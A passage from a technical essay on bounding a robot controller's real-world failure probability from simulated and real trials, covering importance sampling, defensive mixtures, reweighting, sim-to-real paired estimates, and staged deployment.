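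Suppose there are three known sites, and at each one the real conditions fill a tenth of the range in every parameter. Broad sampling has c = 100,000, so 300,000 clean runs provide almost no information about any of the sites. If the three windows don't overlap, the best P takes a third of its draws from each, which gives c = 3. With 300,000 clean runs from this P, the bound is 0.003% at every site, and about 9,000 would meet the target. The bound also holds if the robot moves between the sites in any proportions, because a mixture of the three densities is never higher than the largest of them.

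When the buildings' conditions overlap, sampling in proportion to m reduces c further. If two of the three buildings have identical conditions, drawing a third of the runs from each building still gives c = 3, because the remaining building gets only a third of the runs. Sampling in proportion to m gives each of the two distinct windows half the runs, so c = 2.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from rewards, use the same quantity to describe how hard it is to collect good data. Their candidates are the distributions of situations that different controllers would encounter. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024) defines a form of coverability as the best worst-case density ratio that any data distribution can achieve. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a proof that coverability equals "cumulative reachability", the sum over all situations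 of the highest probability that any candidate controller reaches that situation. This is the sum in Madhusudanarao and Singh's result.

### When the window could be anywhere

Sometimes the engineers know how wide the operating window is but not where it lies, so it could be anywhere inside the sampled box. Each point of the box then belongs to some possible window, and all the windows have the same density, so m is constant. The best P is therefore uniform over the whole box, as in the original broad sampling, and c is the familiar ratio of volumes. The engineers can reduce c only by finding out more about the site.

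Knowing the windows for only some parameters still helps. If engineers know them for payload, motor strength and slope, they can sample those three parameters inside their windows and the other two over their full ranges. If each window covers one-fifth of its parameter's full range, c falls from 3,125 to 25, and the bound after 300,000 clean runs is 0.025%, which meets the target.

### Protection against a wrong estimate

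An estimate of Q can be wrong, and if the simulator samples only the estimated window, c is infinite as soon as some real conditions lie outside it. A mixture avoids this. Let q̂ be the estimated deployment density and u the broad density, and draw half the runs from each:

p = ½q̂ + ½u.

Since p is at least ½q̂, c is at most 2 if the estimate is right. Even if the estimate is wrong, c is at most twice the broad ratio, because p is also at least ½u.

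Statisticians call this defensive importance sampling. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) shows that drawing a share α of the samples from the real distribution limits the ratio to 1/α. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) traces the idea to a 1988 work by Hesterberg. The limit holds whatever distribution supplies the other samples. An engineer can therefore spend half the runs on icy floors with heavy loads, where failures seem most likely, draw the other half from the estimated distribution of real use, and still have c ≤ 2 if that estimate is right.

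A broad component also protects against small errors in the estimated window. Suppose 99% of real trips fall in the window and 1% are spread evenly over the whole sampled range. If the engineers sample only the window, they must assume that nearly all of that 1% fail, which is ten times the target. With the half-and-half mixture, c is still about 2, and 300,000 runs without a failure give a bound of 0.002%.

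The protection is much weaker if the whole window is in the wrong place. With windows of one-fifth, c could be 6,250 and the bound 6.2%. Adding a third component, a box centred on the estimated window and twice as wide in every parameter, helps when the estimate is only slightly off. With a third of the runs from each component, c is at most 3 if the estimate is right and at most 96 if the real window lies anywhere in the larger box. With c at 96, 300,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.096%, just within the target.

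The best share for the broad component is smaller when the learned density is more accurate. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) analyses mixtures in which a fraction δ of the draws comes from a fixed reference density. One term in its error bound is the error of the learned density divided by δ, and another is δ/(1 − δ).

### Skipping conditions already proved safe

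If engineers can prove that the controller is safe under some conditions, they don't need to sample those conditions. Suppose a proof covers a share π of real use, and tests drawn from the rest of Q bound the failure probability there by ε. Then Q(V) ≤ (1 − π)ε. If the proof covers 99% of real use and the target is one failure in a thousand, the tests only need to bound the failure probability on the remaining 1% by one in ten, and 30 clean runs are enough for that.

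Lukashevich, Gorchakov and colleagues (2021) use this idea in *Importance Sampling Approach to Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow* to plan power generation when wind and solar output fluctuates. They first identify fluctuations too small to break any generator or power line limit under the plans they consider, then sample only larger ones, from a mixture with one component for each limit. The rule then applies to these larger fluctuations, with M as the ratio bound.

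In this construction, M equals the number of limits J, and the fluctuations left to sample have a total probability of at most Jη. With these values, the theorem gives a sample size that depends on J² but stays below a fixed number as the target η shrinks, whereas the ordinary formula grows in proportion to 1/η. The method relies on normally distributed fluctuations and linear equations, which make the safe region easy to calculate. Learned robot controllers rarely come with a proof that a region is safe.

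### Reweighting existing runs

If engineers already have the broad runs, they can reuse them with importance weighting, which weights each run by the density ratio r at its condition. The average of these weights over all runs, counting successful runs as zero, has expected value Q(V). For a uniform window, the weight is c inside and zero outside, so the method amounts to finding the failure rate among the runs inside the window.

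Weighting leaves less information than the number of runs suggests. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) gives the effective sample size as

N/(1 + χ²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The formula comes from a limit on the mean squared error of a weighted average, which is proportional to (1 + χ²)/N. Since 1 + χ² equals c for a uniform window, the 300,000 broad runs have an effective sample size of 96, the number expected inside the window.

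Reweighting cannot recover information about conditions that the old sample missed, but a new sample can target them. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which the target is a bell curve restricted to values at least five standard deviations above the mean. Only about one draw in 3.5 million from the full curve lands there, so many samples contain no useful draws. Drawing from an exponential curve that starts at that threshold keeps a large fraction of the sample effective.

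If none of the 300,000 runs fails, counting only the 96 runs in the window gives the same 3.1% bound as multiplying ε by c = 3,125. If 30 runs fail, all outside the window, the violation bound ε rises to 1.36 × 10⁻⁴, and multiplying it by c gives 42%. Even multiplying the observed failure rate of one in 10,000, with no allowance for chance, would give 31%. Counting only the runs in the window still gives 3.1%, which would rise to 4.8% if one of those 96 runs had failed.

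The effective sample size can be misleading when the weights vary. In the earlier example with normally distributed sensor noise over 100 steps, 1 + χ² is 4.6, so 300,000 runs have an effective size of about 65,000. Putting 65,000 into the formula for clean runs would give a bound of 0.005%, but the exact worst case is about 0.08%, because failures may occur where the weights are far above average. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) also warns that the effective sample size alone doesn't fully determine how well weighting works for a particular quantity.

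Rejection sampling avoids this problem but keeps only about N/c of the runs. Almeida and colleagues found that keeping every run and weighting the outcomes was less conservative, using a betting method to compute the bound. An imaginary gambler bets against the claim that the failure rate is at least some value. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20, so we can reject the claim if that happens. When no runs fail, every weighted outcome is zero and the method gives almost exactly cε. The method has an advantage when some runs fail and those runs have low weights.

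Reweighting also requires accurate weights. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (Cai, Jiang and Li, 2024) proves a guarantee for decisions with uncertain costs. When the density ratios are estimated, the possible error grows by the total variation distance between Q and the distribution those ratios imply. For the robot, placing a friction window at 0.600 to 0.800 when it really runs from 0.602 to 0.802 makes this distance 1%, which can add up to one percentage point to the failure probability.

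### Choosing the window after the test

The engineers must fix the window before they see where the failures are. Suppose a controller fails on 5% of runs everywhere in the sampled range. A particular window with 96 runs has only a 0.7% chance of containing no failures, but the range holds 3,125 separate windows of this size, so about 23 of them will contain no failures by chance. An engineer who restricts the robot to one of those 23 and reports a bound of 3.1% is wrong, because the failure rate there is still 5%.

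Dividing β by 3,125 corrects for choosing freely among these windows, but it raises the bound for a window with no failures to about 11%. Moving a window's edges to exclude individual failures adds even more choices. It is cleaner to choose the window from the first test and then run about 3,000 new simulations inside it. The bound obtained by multiplying by c needs no correction, because it already covers every window.

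Testing a controller on the samples used to design it causes a similar error. If engineers retrain a controller until it succeeds in all 300,000 sampled conditions, the 96 successes in the window are a result of the training, so the retrained controller needs new test runs.

### The price of a real trial

If the simulator is accurate, N broad runs give about as much evidence as N/c runs in deployment, so broad simulation is cheaper when one real trial costs more than c simulated runs. The table uses assumed costs of a tenth of a cent per simulated run and 50 dollars per real trial, so the two break even at c = 50,000. The target is again one failure in a thousand at 95% confidence.

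| Source of the runs | Clean runs needed | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Broad simulation, windows of 1/5 | 9.4 million | 9,400 |
| Broad simulation, windows of 1/10 | 300 million | 300,000 |
| Half-and-half mixture, estimate right | 5,990 | 6 |
| Simulation inside the window | 2,995 | 3 |
| Real trials | 2,995 | 150,000 |

If the engineers can describe the right window, simulating it is by far the cheapest option. It may be worth spending thousands of dollars to measure the building before paying for more broad runs.

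The cost comparison leaves out two advantages of real trials. Robots in normal use meet conditions at the frequencies given by Q, even if nobody can write Q down, and they also meet hazards missing from the simulator. But failures in these trials can damage the robot or injure someone, so engineers usually want evidence from simulation first.

Existing broad runs replace very few real trials. If the simulator is accurate and c = 3,125, the 300,000 clean runs reduce the real trials needed from 2,995 to about 2,900.

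### Combining a few real trials with many simulations

Several recent methods use simulation to get more information from each real trial. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pair each real trial with a simulation of the same setup. They estimate real performance as

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

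The first average uses many simulations, and the second corrects their bias. If simulated and real scores rise and fall together, the differences between them vary less than the real scores do, so the estimate is more precise than one from real trials alone.

Researchers tested a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate, using other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and 700 further simulations, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. By their measure of trials saved, matching that precision without simulation would have required over 25% more effort on hardware. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For a general-purpose robot model with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20%. When they left out a difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05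 and simulation no longer helped.

More simulations cannot remove the uncertainty in the correction, because that uncertainty depends on the 60 pairs. The guarantee also requires all the setups to come from the deployment distribution. Badithela and colleagues met this requirement only approximately, because they drew the real objects from a collection of about 120 and the extra simulated ones from a separate online library.

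The savings can be larger when the simulator reproduces recorded events closely. *Sim2Val* (2025) compares real driving logs with reconstructions of the same scenes. For the closest distance to other road users at intersections, the correlation between real and simulated values was above 0.9, and 138 paired real samples gave the same precision as 807 real samples alone. But Badithela and colleagues point out that control variates, the statistical method used there, don't guarantee the stated confidence for small samples. In their tests, coverage could get worse as they added simulations.

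*X4Val* (2026) trains a model, partly on data from other settings, to predict real results, so it does not need exact pairs. The samples in the final estimate must still come from the deployment distribution. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which evaluates fine manipulation, keeps the pairs and assigns about 90% of the permitted error probability to the correction, because the correction depends on the few real trials.

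Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators only to choose the imaginary gambler's bets. The gambler wins or loses according to real results, so the confidence interval is valid even if every simulator is wrong, and good simulators make it narrower. The method gradually shifts its bets towards the simulators that have best predicted the results so far. Engineers can check the interval after every trial and stop at any time. In tests with artificial data and three real robots, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those from the established methods used for comparison. The reduction was 32% with up to 30 trials and 10% with up to ten.

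These methods do little for a controller that almost never fails. If all 60 real trials and their simulated counterparts succeed, the robot could still fail in reality in up to 4.9% of setups where the simulation succeeds, which is the same bound that 60 real trials give alone. Betting has the same limit. When testing a claimed failure rate m, the largest permitted bet multiplies the stake by 1/(1 − m) after each success. After n successes, the gambler can reject m only if (1 − m)ⁿ ≤ β, which is the fixed-controller formula. Thirty real trials without a failure therefore can't give a bound below 9.5%, however good the simulators are. These methods are mainly useful for measuring success rates well below 100%, where both successes and failures provide information.

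### Testing a replacement on the old controller's records

A company that already uses a safe controller can test a replacement before running it on the real system. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) trains a candidate in simulation and evaluates it on real runs made by the current controller. Both controllers choose actions with some randomness. At each step, the weight is the candidate's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the current controller's probability of taking it. Multiplying these weights along a run and applying them to its costs estimates what the candidate would cost in reality.

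These weights are density ratios between the actions of the candidate controller and those of the current one, with the real conditions unchanged. As with noise drawn at every step, the ratios multiply, so if the candidate is up to 1.1 times as likely to choose each action, the weight can reach 13,800 after 100 steps. Tangri and Calliess therefore discourage the candidate from departing far from the current controller. They deploy it only when an upper limit on its expected cost is below the permitted cost, and simulator errors affect only how much real data this takes.

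The guarantee covers an unlimited sequence of replacements. In its simplest form, the first test gets half of the total permitted error probability, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on. These shares add up to the total, so the probability of ever deploying an unsafe controller stays within it. Each candidate controller must be trained and selected without using the records that will test it.

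Tangri and Calliess evaluated the method on three benchmarks, using one computer model as the real environment and a deliberately optimistic one as the simulator. With a total error probability of 10%, the deployed controllers met the safety requirement and earned more reward than those from the other safe methods. Two of the tasks required up to 10 million steps in the "real" environment, which at 50 steps a second would take more than two days of continuous operation. They name the amount of data as the main limitation and also assume the real environment doesn't change.

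### Expanding deployment in stages

A company can also start with a small fleet and expand it as long as there are no failures. But a pilot without failures justifies very little expansion on its own. After T runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 3/T, and at that rate a failure in the next 5T runs is almost certain.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, show how much more a company can conclude from accident-free operation if it already has good reason to think the system has no dangerous faults. Suppose the prior probability that the system has no such faults is 0.9, and nothing is assumed about how often a fault would cause accidents if there were one. After T runs without an accident, the probability of no accident in the next 5T runs is at least 94%. The worst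 case is a fault that has about a 70% chance of causing no accident in the first T runs but is likely to cause one in the next 5T.

A fixed fleet with a clean record over two months could therefore continue for another ten at this level of confidence. A growing fleet uses up the allowance faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, a clean first year would justify about another year and a half of operation. After five clean years, opening a second, identical factory would shorten the further period from 7.2 years to 5.8.

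The prior probability that the system has no faults matters more than the length of the pilot. At 95% confidence, a prior of 0.82 justifies further operation for only as long as the pilot lasted, and a prior of 0.5 justifies a fifth of that. Bishop and colleagues think a high prior is plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as a program that brakes when a sensor detects an obstacle, but not for a whole self-driving system. For complex systems, they suggest replacing the belief that there are no faults with the belief that the failure rate is too low to matter over the period in question. Simulation could help justify that belief, although a 95% confidence level from a test isn't a 95% prior probability.

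The calculation assumes that the vehicles and their use stay the same, and one accident removes the confidence it provides. If a company changes how it uses the robot, the density ratio applies again, with past operation as the sampling distribution. Suppose the robot has made 3,000 trips without an accident, 5% of them over a loading ramp. If the company raises the ramp's share to 10% and conditions on the ramp stay the same, c = 2 and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the robot has never used the ramp, c is infinite, and the company needs to run some supervised trips there first.
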